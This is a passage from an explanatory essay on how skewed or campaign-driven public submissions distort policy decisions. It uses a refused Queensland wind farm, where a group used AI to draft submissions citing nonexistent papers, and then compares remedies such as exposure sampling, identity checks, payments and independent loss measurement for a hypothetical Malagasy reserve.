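RenewEconomy's *Industry slams axing of $1 billion wind farm as "highly political"* points out that the minister's own decision notice gives a narrower basis for that figure. Of 554 submissions, 142 came from local residents, and 88% of those, about 125, objected. These residents chose to write in, and supporters have less reason to do so, so the share of objectors among all residents could be much lower.

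Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against renewable energy projects, had set up an online portal for objections. Mellish (2025), an opposition member of the state parliament, said that the group gathered around 380 of the 470 individual submissions against the wind farm. If that is right, at least 255 of the 380 came from people who did not live nearby, even if every local objector used the portal. A senator later asked the group's vice-president how many of its objectors were local. The answer was "No idea", according to RenewEconomy's *'Sloppy', 'misleading', and funded by whom?*

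The same senator said that seven of the 15 references in the group's own submission were false. One was to a report on contamination from a wind farm that doesn't exist. *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (Pam, 2025) quotes a Guardian investigation in which the group's submission writer admitted using AI to help write more than 100 submissions to governments. This is firmer evidence of AI use than in California, but it concerns what the group itself wrote and doesn't show that the 380 individuals were invented or that AI wrote their objections.

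The local opposition seems to have been real too. Kelly (2025), who represents the area in parliament and supported the refusal, said residents had formed a preservation group with more than 100 members. Kelly also said that landholders with turbines may receive payments, but their neighbours "wear the cost with no say". Distance from the site therefore doesn't adequately measure who loses, since a paid landholder and an unpaid neighbour may live equally close.

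### Comparing the remedies

Officials and developers can guard against bad data in several ways, which address different faults.

| Remedy | Invented people | Exaggeration | Missing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample people by their exposure to the outcome | Keeps most out | Little effect | Brings them in |
| Check identities | Keeps most out | No effect | May exclude more |
| Attach real payments | Makes them costly | Reduces it if the question is well designed | No effect |
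| Measure losses independently | No effect | Reduces it | Helps if officials look for them |

Sampling by exposure means choosing respondents according to how much the decision would affect them. For the reserve, researchers could interview 200 of the thousand herding families and 1,000 distant households, and report the two groups separately. If losses vary by about $300 between families, an estimate of the total local loss from 200 interviews would typically be off by about $19,000. Because the researchers choose whom to ask, a campaign can't add thousands of volunteers to the sample, though it can still try to persuade the people chosen.

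Identity checks would have stopped anyone from using another person's name in California, where the agency has considered a secure portal for comments. But real people could still send a text that a campaign wrote for them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies should treat form letters as a sign of how widespread a concern is, but not as independent technical evidence, and should flag near-duplicates that AI systems produce for a single organisation. Spotting these duplicates will get harder as AI systems give each message different wording. Identity checks can also put local people at risk. A Malagasy farmer who admits to clearing forest could go to prison, so anyone who checks names should keep them separate from the answers.

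Requiring real payments works best with distant endorsers, who can afford them. A compulsory $1.50 tax would discourage support from households that merely like the idea of a reserve. Officials would learn much less from it about the herders, whose poverty limits what they can pay. An offer of money that they can refuse would give the herders a real stake.

Independent measurement is the most useful remedy for a small group with large losses, because it doesn't depend on their answers or their wealth. Officials can count livestock, map fields from satellite images or check past sales, as Colorado does when ranchers claim for indirect losses. They can then use the results to weight people's votes. Some families may buy extra goats or clear extra land before the count to raise their claim, so officials need to base the count on a date before they announce the plan. Measurement will still miss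 losses that leave no record, such as losing the option to gather food after a cyclone.

A rough measurement might be enough for the reserve. If officials measure well-being by the logarithm of income and weight votes by what people have at stake, the herders win when each family loses more than about 28% of its income. Most of the estimated range for the Malagasy corridor is above that level, but losses at the lower end would not stop the reserve.
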